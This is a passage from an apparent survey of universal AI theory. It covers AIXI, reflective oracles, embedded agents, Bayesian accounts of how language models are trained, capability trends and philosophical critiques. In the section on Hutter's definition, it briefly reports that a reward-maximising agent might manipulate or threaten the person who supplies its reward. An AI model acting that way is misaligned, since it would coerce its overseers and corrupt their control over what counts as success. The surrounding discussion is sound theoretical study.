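Leike and colleagues also show that an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle. The program proposes answers to the first *k* questions and runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps. If the results contradict the answers, it goes back and tries others. Otherwise, it moves on to *k* + 1. Every answer eventually converges, so this oracle is limit computable.

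### What the players learn

Wyeth and colleagues prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They say the 2016 paper had not fully proved one. In matching pennies, if Anna and Ben care little about anything beyond the next round, they eventually choose heads and tails about equally often.

This is surprising, because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both sides have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding a small random real number to each reward almost always prevents exact ties, and the players then fail to reach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of programs doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes to the rewards. The oracle's freedom in dividing up missing probability can also make the two values exactly equal.

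If the players must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give Anna and Ben dogmatic priors of the kind that can trap AIXI. Anna repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always chooses heads, so she wins two-thirds of the rounds and he wins the rest. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but both expect disaster if they change anything.

Thompson sampling avoids this outcome. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use it in any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best reply approaches 1. The result applies only to situations that the players encounter, so they may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

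All these results require the players to share an oracle. Two reflective oracles can divide missing probability differently, so players with different oracles may not make consistent predictions. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Beliefs about oneself

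An agent with a reflective oracle can have accurate beliefs about other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by replacing environments with universes. A universe gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and the responses to them, and the agent updates its beliefs after each action and each response.

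Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior gives the true universe positive weight, the agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge to the true probabilities. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because changing the prior can change what the agent does, and so change the universe that the prior has to include. They therefore construct a class of hypotheses that includes all computable universes as well as universes containing agents of this kind. They do this with reflective oracles and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists.

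The agent's own choice can now be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it holds fixed the probability *p* that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

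In evidential decision theory, the agent instead values an action by what it should expect *given* that it takes the action. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better if *s* is above 3/4, and against an exact copy *s* is 1. The two calculations also differ if the environment can predict the agent's choice, for example by reading its program beforehand. For AIXI they always agree, because its actions never change the weights of its candidate environments.

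Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential calculation, arguing that it makes new forms of cooperation possible and fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason settles which calculation is rational. They prove that their agents converge to a state in which each policy is nearly optimal according to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs could still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

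### A boundary made of cells

Reflective oracles put agents inside the world but leave them with unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that has to fit inside its environment. Its example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, but the grid can simulate any computer.

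The agent is a machine made of finitely many cells. Some hold its internal state, and others are its inputs and outputs. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so only outside cells within *k* cells of the internal state can affect it during the next *k* steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if these surrounding cells are exactly the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process.

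Here the separation of agent and environment follows from a condition that may not hold. If the agent has inputs on only one side, a moving pattern of cells could reach it from the other side and change its internal state without passing through the inputs. The theorem would then not apply, much as the usual model doesn't fit a robot that overheats its own processor.

An agent in this model is always smaller than its world, however much memory it has. Lewandowski and colleagues make the agent's goal to maximise interactivity, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They show that an agent with this goal does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. But interactivity is not a reward for doing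 a task, so these results leave open how an agent inside its world should pursue a goal set by someone else.

### Which difficulties have a formal answer

Mutual prediction and the problem of including an agent among its own hypotheses both have formal answers for agents with unlimited computing power and a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, and show that its policy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself. But the proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI requires a further technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

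An agent's death can be modeled mathematically in several consistent ways, but the theory doesn't determine which one fits a real machine. Damage that changes how an agent reasons is harder to handle. A designer can describe a known fault as part of the environment, but none of these theorems establishes how a limited agent can act well when its next action may alter the program that chooses all later ones. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence.

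## What the theory explains and predicts about trained AI systems

Engineers developed large language models by training neural networks to predict the next piece of text, and later also to earn rewards, rather than by approximating AIXI. They found that the results kept improving. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory of universal AI has not been the main driver of modern AI. The theory may still explain why these methods work, because the best predictor that such training can produce is a Bayesian mixture like the one AIXI uses to plan.

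### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is never given to the network. Before each toss, the network outputs a probability of heads. Its log-loss for the toss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result, which is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 2 bits if it was 1/4. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the average loss.

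After heads, heads, heads, tails, the network has the lowest average loss if it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Averaged over all coins, a particular sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails has a probability of *h*! *t*! / (*h* + *t* + 1)!, which is 1/20 for these four tosses and 1/30 for the same four followed by another heads. Out of 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 therefore begin this way, and heads comes next in about 2,000 of them. Predicting 2/3 gives an average loss of 0.918 bits on these sequences, while predicting the observed frequency of 3/4 gives 0.943 bits.

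A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the same answer, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) = 4/6. The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule to reach this answer, because training rewards any calculation that produces the right number.

The argument works for any collection of sources. Let *w*<sub>ν</sub> be the share of training sequences that come from source ν, and let ξ be the mixture of all the sources with these shares. The network's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for the individual symbols, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum of losses. If ρ is the network's distribution over sequences, its average total loss is

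$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term is the entropy of the training data, which no network can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from ξ. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the only minimum. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this result in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and credit it to 2019 work by Pedro Ortega and others.

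To predict as the mixture does, a network has to infer from the beginning of a sequence which source probably produced it, and adapt its predictions without changing its parameters. The review uses this to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call the training process meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn, and the result an amortised Bayesian predictor, because the heavy computation happens once, during training.

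The training data take the place of a prior. If half of the training coins had been fair and the other half two-headed, a single tails would show that the coin was fair, and the target after the same four tosses would be 1/2.

The derivation also explains some limits of prompting. A prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails makes the coin predictor expect heads with a probability of about 0.7. But no prompt made of coin tosses can prepare the predictor for a batch of coins in which half have a bias of 0.3 and half a bias of 0.7. After any such prompt, its beliefs have a single peak, which narrows as the prompt gets longer, but the batch requires two. Genewein and colleagues report that the same problem arises in most Bayesian models, even if the training data included every task in the batch.

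### Capacity, optimisation and data

The derivation identifies the best possible network but doesn't show that training finds it. The network must be able to represent the mixture, training must find the right parameters, and the average must cover the whole distribution of sequences, which no finite dataset does. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, call the assumptions about capacity and optimisation "unrealistic" and remark that the conclusion follows tautologically once they are granted.

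Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine a network whose average loss per sequence is η bits above the minimum. They measure its error by the squared difference between its probabilities and those of the true source, summed over the sequence. Averaged over sources, weighted by their shares of the training data, the network's error exceeds that of the mixture by at most 0.69η. But for a single source with share *w*, the bound is of order log(1/*w*) + η/*w*, and they prove that the second term can be that large for the universal prior.

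The proof takes a good predictor and makes it worse in a case so rare that its average loss barely rises. For example, a sequence of bits might follow a fixed rule and have a beginning shared by only one training sequence in a million. After that beginning, the modified predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 1,000 bits. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss in one sequence out of a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most a thousandth of a bit. But those 1,000 predictions are useless to anyone who needs to predict this particular sequence.

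Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain how a model can have excellent benchmark averages and still fail at rare tasks. Their theorem also supports an obvious remedy. If developers raise a family of tasks from a millionth of the training data to a hundredth, the term η/*w* for that family becomes 10,000 times smaller, provided the network still comes equally close to the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces damage of this kind. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked and revised.)

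A network trained on limited data may give zero probability to something that never occurred in training but can occur later, which makes its log-loss infinite. If one measures squared error instead, the error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The rate depends on constants that vary with the data and the length of the sequences, so the theorem doesn't determine how many sequences are enough.

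The coin example is also much simpler than the training of a language model, because we know the coin example's sources and their shares. Nobody knows these for the text of the internet, and we can divide that text into sources in many ways. In the extreme case, each document is its own source. A network that fits its training text perfectly is a Bayesian mixture under every such division, so we learn little from calling it Bayesian until somebody specifies the sources independently and checks the predictions.

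### Small networks that match the ideal

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared small trained networks with exact Bayesian predictors. They used ten prediction tasks for which the Bayesian answer is easy to calculate, such as predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. Each sequence of 20 observations came from a new source drawn from a known prior. The networks used an LSTM, a design that reads one observation at a time and updates an internal memory. After training, their predictions were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian predictor.

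Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with the Bayesian predictor's. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails, so it ends in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may end in different states. The researchers could translate the networks' memory into the Bayesian predictor's with little error, but the reverse translation was not always accurate, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. The close match in predictions is stronger evidence than the similarity in memory, which is weak evidence on its own because in some tasks even untrained networks had memory states that translated well.

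Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on much richer sources. In one experiment, the sources were random trees of the kind MC-AIXI-CTW uses as candidate environments. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction for these sources. The researchers trained five network designs in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. The largest Transformer, a smaller version of the networks behind today's language models, matched context tree weighting on 6,000 test sequences, and the largest LSTM came close.

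On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. Context tree weighting works at any length, so the Transformer had matched its predictions without learning a procedure that also works on longer sequences. The derivation covers only sequences of the training length, so this result doesn't contradict it. But two predictors can match perfectly in testing and still differ greatly outside the tested range.

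In another experiment, the sources were random programs for a small universal computer with seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, so this approximates the universal prior with limits on running time and output. No one can compute the ideal prediction here, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but the researchers describe it as rather loose. Transformers trained on the random programs were also slightly more accurate than chance on 15 unfamiliar algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their networks share the universality of the ideal predictor.

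### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Researchers can test a language model for consistency without knowing its prior. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's present prediction must equal the average of her possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome. After three heads in four tosses, the coin predictor gives heads a probability of 4/6. This would become 5/7 after another heads and 4/7 after tails, and the weighted average is (4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6. A model whose average differs from its present prediction is not Bayesian under any such prior. According to the review by Genewein and colleagues, Falck and others found systematic violations of this rule in state-of-the-art language models.

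*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It examined models from five families that had only been through pre-training, the stage in which models learn to predict text. When given evidence, larger and more capable models updated their probabilities for propositions more coherently with Bayes' theorem. This trend is expected if larger networks come closer to the minimum, but a model can be more coherent than smaller models and still make large errors.

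*BayesBench* (2026) measured the size of such errors with coins of bias 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each model saw 100 flips, one at a time, and had to predict the next. The benchmark compared its probability for heads with the Bayesian value under a uniform prior. Most models adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently became far too confident. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian value is about 0.75, so a prediction close to 1 is a serious mistake.

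The test assumes a uniform prior, but a model may start with a different one. If it began as though it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, it would correctly give heads a probability of only 0.625 after those 100 flips. Staying near the middle may therefore reflect a sensible belief that most coins are almost fair. The overconfidence is harder to justify this way, because it would require a prior that nearly rules out moderately biased coins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also used biased coins, and its title gives a more optimistic summary of how models respond to more flips.

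*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models for both internal consistency and agreement with a known posterior, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. Larger models may still be more coherent than smaller ones, so the studies do not necessarily conflict.

It is less clear what the violations imply for the theory, because the derivation concerns whether a network is Bayesian in predicting text. Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, when the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test is correct 90% of the time. The right answer is about 0.9%, but many people say 90%. An ideal predictor of what people write would give that mistake a high probability. Models trained further, for example to follow instructions, are also no longer optimized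 only for log-loss on text.

Genewein and colleagues defend the theory against such findings by pointing out that it predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss. They are right, but this restriction makes the theory hard to refute with language models, since any deviation can be attributed to the gap between the ideal and practice. The bounds from Li and Teng would allow a stricter test if researchers could measure η, but that requires the entropy of the training text, which nobody knows.

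### From prediction to action

A similar derivation applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a network to earn reward. If each training episode is a task drawn from some distribution, the policy with the highest average reward is the Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution. But the training signal is less informative than in prediction, because an agent receives only the rewards of the actions it tried, while a network that learns to predict is given the correct next symbol every time.

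Mikulik and colleagues included four tasks of this kind. In each, the agent had 20 turns on two slot machines with unknown payouts and had to decide how long to keep testing each machine. This problem has an exact solution, based on an index that the statistician John Gittins devised. After reinforcement learning, the networks earned essentially the same reward as the optimal policy. This is good evidence that training can produce near-optimal exploration in a problem with two actions and 20 steps.

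For larger problems such evidence is very hard to obtain, because nobody can compute the optimal policy for comparison. A chess program's victories, for example, show that it is better than its opponents, but not how often it misses the best move. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far language models learn to make decisions through reinforcement learning, and how closely the planning software around them resembles the planning step in AIXI.

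Developers can also turn a pure predictor into an agent by having it predict what a skilled person would do and then executing the predicted actions. In a variant called Algorithm Distillation in the compression review, a Transformer learned to predict the records of other programs learning from reward. It then improved at new tasks within its context, while its parameters stayed fixed.

Imitation goes wrong if the person in the records knew something that the records leave out. Suppose a machine breaks down because part A or part B is worn, each half of the time. An expert mechanic can hear which part is worn and replaces it, and the machine always works again. The records list the replacements and the results but not the sounds. A network that predicts these records perfectly will choose A and B equally often. After replacing either part, it will predict with certainty that the machine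 works, because every repair in the records succeeded, but it will have chosen the worn part only half of the time.

The network treats its own choice as evidence about the fault, which was reasonable when an expert was choosing. More records of expert choices would not correct this error, because the network already predicts them perfectly. AIXI avoids the error because its actions never change the weights it gives to candidate environments. A trained network has to learn how its own choices differ from an expert's, either by acting itself or from data that show the results of uninformed choices. Genewein and colleagues warn that observing others can fail to provide the causal information needed to learn to make decisions.

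### What the theory predicts about capability

Even a complete explanation of training would not amount to a forecast of what a particular system can do. The theory contains three kinds of result that bear on capability:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open for a given system |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on reward | No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior | How far below the ceiling the system is |
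| Bound on learning from data | On a source with prior weight *w*, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than a predictor that knows the source | How close the system is to the mixture |
| Improvement with computation | Some approximations of AIXI approach it from below as they compute for longer | How much improvement an affordable amount of computation brings |

The ceiling applies to an average over all computable tasks, so it doesn't limit a model's score on a mathematics exam. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm, such as a large Transformer with its training procedure, may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, even if AIXI has the same training data. As the benchmark covers more tasks, AIXI eventually does better. The ceiling is also the same for a pocket calculator and a data centre, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

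If a data source has a prior weight of one in a million, the Bayesian mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits more than that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the sequence. Over 1,000 symbols, that is at most 0.02 bits per symbol. If tasks occur as often as their prior weights imply, no predictor has a lower average loss than the mixture, so no network can learn from fewer examples on average. Applying the bound to a language model would require knowing the prior weight of a task such as translating legal contracts, and how much worse the model predicts than the mixture.

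*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* derives how long an agent must compute to find a solution. The agent tries courses of action, beginning with those most likely under its model. If the solution has a description of ℓ bits under that model and takes time *T* to carry out, the search takes about 2<sup>ℓ</sup>*T*. With ℓ = 40 and *T* = 1 second, this is roughly 35,000 years. If learning from earlier problems lets the agent describe the solution in 20 bits, the search takes about 12 days.

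This formula explains why learning from past solutions can help far more than a faster processor, since each bit saved halves the search. But the formula does not include the size of the network or the amount of training. Using it to make forecasts would require knowing how quickly ℓ falls as a network grows, which the theory of optimal agents does not specify.

Long-run guarantees, such as the one for AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, have the same gap, because they set no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the guaranteed performance. None of these results includes a threshold, such as a number of parameters above which a network can write a working compiler.

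### Measured trends

The average loss of a trained network is the entropy of the data plus the gap η. Researchers have measured how fast this loss falls as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow, and scaling laws are equations fitted to those measurements. Genewein and colleagues report that performance often follows approximate power laws, though they mention cases in which simple laws break down.

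A power law would mean that the gap shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *N* is, for example, the number of parameters. If α were 0.3, a network ten times as large would have about half the gap. If it were 0.1, halving the gap would take a network about 1,000 times as large. The mixture is the minimum in both cases, so the optimality results can't be used to predict α. The amount of training data also matters. The language model Chinchilla did better than larger models that had too little training data for their size.

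Scaling laws predict loss more directly than they predict capability. Li and Teng's theorem implies that two networks with almost the same average loss can differ greatly on a rare task. Forecasters therefore also extrapolate benchmark results. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast "effective compute" grows by multiplying three measured yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. They don't derive a rate of progress from it, and write that exponential growth in effective compute may lead to linear or exponential growth in capabilities, or anything in between.

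METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. This length is the model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, reported that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

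These figures are uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, and the trend, which has already sped up once, may change again. But the figures describe particular systems at particular dates. Nobody could have derived the 16-hour figure from the definition of AIXI, which does not involve how long skilled people take to do a task. The horizon also does not show how close the model is to optimal, because METR compares the model with people.

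### Google DeepMind's case for current methods

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues combine several of these results to argue that the current approach could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". By superintelligence they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Training on log-loss pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture of its sources, and the broader the training data, the closer this mixture may come to the universal one. The results on AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does, and developers can add search, planning software and reinforcement learning to turn predictions into decisions.

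Genewein and colleagues add that the arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment", and they do not rule out that fundamental shortcomings of the approach will soon become apparent. Today's models still have clear weaknesses in learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

The evidence for the steps is uneven. The first has a proof for ideal training and good experimental support in small networks, but results in language models are mixed. The second depends on the data. Internet text covers many human activities but falls far short of all computable sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random programs have the opposite problem, since they rarely resemble anything people want done. The step from prediction to action has the least support, because AIQI's proof requires a hypothetical oracle and the networks shown to act near-optimally have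 only been tested on a task with two slot machines.

The claim that current methods face no theoretical obstacle is also modest, because AIXItl faces none either and is still far too slow to use. The case for current methods therefore depends on how quickly they approach the ideal as networks grow, which researchers can so far only measure.

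## Arguments over whether optimality results are a theory of intelligence

Researchers can accept every theorem about AIXI and still disagree about whether the theorems amount to a theory of intelligence. In the abstract of his thesis, Legg describes how powerful such agents are in theory, then asks, "Surely then artificial intelligence has been solved?" and answers, "Not quite." The agents need infinite computing resources, and up to 2008 researchers had mainly used the theory to study superintelligent machines mathematically. The theory's defenders concede these limits, so critics can't refute them just by pointing out that nobody can run AIXI.

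### A definition for a problem that lacked one

Hutter's case for the theory starts from a computer with no limits:

1. Unlimited computing power would not solve tasks such as driving, because nobody has stated exactly what they are.
2. AIXI is an exact statement of the general problem of artificial intelligence.
3. A field usually leaps forward when someone gives one of its vague concepts an exact definition.
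4. Therefore AIXI is progress, even though no computer can run it.

Hutter supports the third premise with a list of concepts that includes sets, infinitesimals, energy and temperature. He also compares AI to mathematics after Russell's paradox, a contradiction in early set theory that mathematicians removed by agreeing on formal axioms. But his list contains only successes, and an exact definition can also be useless. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. Chen takes his standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a new definition to be exact, simple, reasonably close to ordinary usage and fruitful for science. Nobody can be sure that a definition is fruitful until other scientific results have been built on it.

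The second premise is more doubtful. AIXI maximises a reward that arrives from outside, so good driving isn't part of its definition. Hutter expects people to supply the reward, because they want to decide what is good. A driving instructor could press a button whenever she is satisfied, without ever defining good driving. The agent's task is then to get the button pressed, and Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the things a reward maximiser might do. AIXI exactly defines the problem of collecting reward, but someone still has to make the reward match the task. The ACAS X engineers needed nine rounds of adjustments to do this for a problem as narrow as collision warnings.

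### Poe's chess automaton

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. In arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the one before, so Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do it with gears. In chess the opponent can reply in different ways, and Poe thought that no fixed mechanism could cope with this.

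Shannon's exhaustive search shows what Poe missed, which is that a machine can go through all the replies. Shannon described it in 1950, 47 years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, uses this history to defend "unbounded analysis", the study of programs that would need impossible amounts of computing power:

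1. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. Someone who can't describe a program that would work on an unlimited computer therefore can't describe one that works on a real computer.
3. Such a person needs more than faster hardware, because she is confused about what work the problem requires, as Poe was about chess.
4. AIXI is a description of that work for an agent that collects rewards and that nothing in its environment can damage.
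5. Therefore AIXI removes a confusion about general intelligence that faster hardware would have left in place.

(The unlimited computer has to be a very generous one, since AIXI is not computable. With an ordinary computer that merely has enough time and memory, the argument applies to AIXItl.)

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Engineers have trained networks to translate between languages without being able to write down how the finished networks do it. This is consistent with the second premise, because the training procedure is itself a program that they can describe, but they can describe it while understanding very little about translation. Natural selection also produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Yudkowsky could reply that people who build a system this way don't know what it will do, and that he is interested in unbounded analysis largely because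 he wants to know.

Yudkowsky also warns that an unbounded solution can leave out the hard part. For example, if an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals, unlimited computing power would let it simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this method can't check a successor as powerful as the agent itself. AIXI similarly leaves out the possibility that an agent could destroy itself, for instance by dropping an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky says nobody has even an unbounded solution for that case.

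Chess also shows how much work can remain after the unbounded solution is known. Deep Blue relied on Shannon's other proposal, a search of limited depth, and on decades of improvements to it. Genewein and colleagues write that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search, which depends on better prior assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of value. Programmers who followed Shannon could at least start from the exact method and cut the search short. Cutting AIXI down in a similar way produced MC-AIXI-CTW, which played small games, but today's large systems came mostly from other work.

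### What an upper limit is worth

Legg and Genewein and colleagues also value AIXI as a limit on what any machine could achieve:

1. Under the universal prior, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI.
2. Expected reward under the universal prior measures general intelligence.
3. To know the limit of a quantity is to know something about it, even if nothing ever reaches that limit.
4. Therefore the theory contains knowledge about the intelligence of every possible machine.

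The first premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the second. The measure changes with the reference machine, and *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) treats this as a symptom of a much larger mistake in how researchers think about AI. In 2008 Legg expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors count against this, unless someone can define "simple" in a way that excludes them. Legg also mentions the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's suggestion to let an agent keep its memory between test environments, so that it can adapt to the reference machine. This would help an agent that experiments, but not one whose prior discourages it from trying anything new.

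Genewein and colleagues' comparison with thermodynamics supports their point that such a theory need not provide a recipe for an engine. It also fits the history, since people built steam engines before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence may also arrive before its theory is complete.

The analogy with Carnot's limit on heat engines fails when someone tries to use the limit. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5%, of that heat into work. An engineer whose engine converts 40% knows how far it falls below the limit, and that raising the upper temperature to 1,000 kelvin would lift the limit to 70%. Nobody can compute AIXI's score, and the score is the same for every machine. The bound on how much data a Bayesian predictor needs is closer to Carnot's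 formula, because it gives a number once someone has fixed the prior weight of the source.

In 2012, Hutter instead compared universal AI to superstring theory. He described each as the most promising candidate for a grand unification of its field, though he acknowledged marked differences between them. In physics, a more general theory lets people treat older ones as approximations, and he argued that universal AI does the same for existing approaches to AI.

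Physicists can derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's and calculate how large the error is at a given speed. Hutter can write prediction, games and supervised learning as special cases of AIXI's problem, but it is much harder to show that AIXI then does what the specialised method does. Solomonoff's method predicts sequences extremely well, so one would expect AIXI to match it when correct predictions earn the reward. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still listed this as an open question, and a year later Hutter called the existing results weak and limited. Leike and Hutter have since used dogmatic priors to show that a far-sighted AIXI can fail to match Solomonoff's method. The theory therefore unifies many problems, but few proofs connect it to the methods people use. Comparing it to string theory is also risky for defenders,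 because no experiment has confirmed string theory.

### Wang: intelligence requires scarcity

The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks that the theory is about the wrong subject. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what he means by insufficient. The system has limited memory and processing time, it has to work in real time, and nobody specifies the content of its tasks before building it. His argument runs as follows:

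1. Intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. A theory may simplify its subject, but it can't remove a feature that defines the subject.
3. The theory of AIXI removes the shortage of resources.
4. Therefore it is not a theory of intelligence.

The second premise is reasonable. A theory of traffic jams that assumed infinitely wide roads would have no jams to explain. Defenders have to reject the first premise, and Legg does. He cares whether a machine can solve a huge range of problems, and he writes that he doesn't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient one. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of his definition but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. Without such a requirement, a system could adapt to its shortages in its own way and still be bad at everything.

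Wang's definition does not imply that a faster processor makes a system less intelligent. Real machines always have limited time and memory, so the definition still applies to them as they become more capable, and it excludes only the ideal agent.

Wang also makes a claim that doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and don't necessarily come to resemble them as their resources grow. Some approximations of AIXI do approach it as they compute for longer. But in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players with small memories can sustain cooperation, while players with unlimited resources betray each other from the start. So Wang is right that convergence isn't guaranteed, and for a particular design someone has to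 prove it or measure it.

*The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) goes further and denies that minor revisions of the traditional models can accommodate scarce knowledge and resources. Bounded optimality is a test of this claim. It keeps expected utility and accounts for limited computing power, but it still assumes sufficient knowledge, because the designer needs a probability for every environment.

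Philosophers have a similar dispute about human rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that nobody can check all of their beliefs for consistency, and that some epistemologists therefore doubt whether complete consistency is the right standard. But one can use an unattainable standard to compare attempts without blaming anyone for falling short of it. AIXI could be a standard of this kind even if Wang is right that no intelligent system could be like it.

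### Chollet: skill is only the product

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, explain his view and build on it. Applied to AIXI, it gives this argument:

1. A skill is a solution to a particular problem. Intelligence is what produces such solutions.
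2. A designer can give a system almost any skill by building it in or by supplying enough training.
3. Intelligence is therefore the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its success at tasks.
4. The Legg–Hutter measure counts the reward that an agent collects, however the agent came by its skills.
5. Therefore a high score on that measure does not show high intelligence.

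Legg agrees with part of this. On his measure, a chess computer like Deep Blue scores below a very basic program that records which actions brought reward after which observations, because the chess computer can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. He thinks the field of AI went backwards by building ever more specialised systems.

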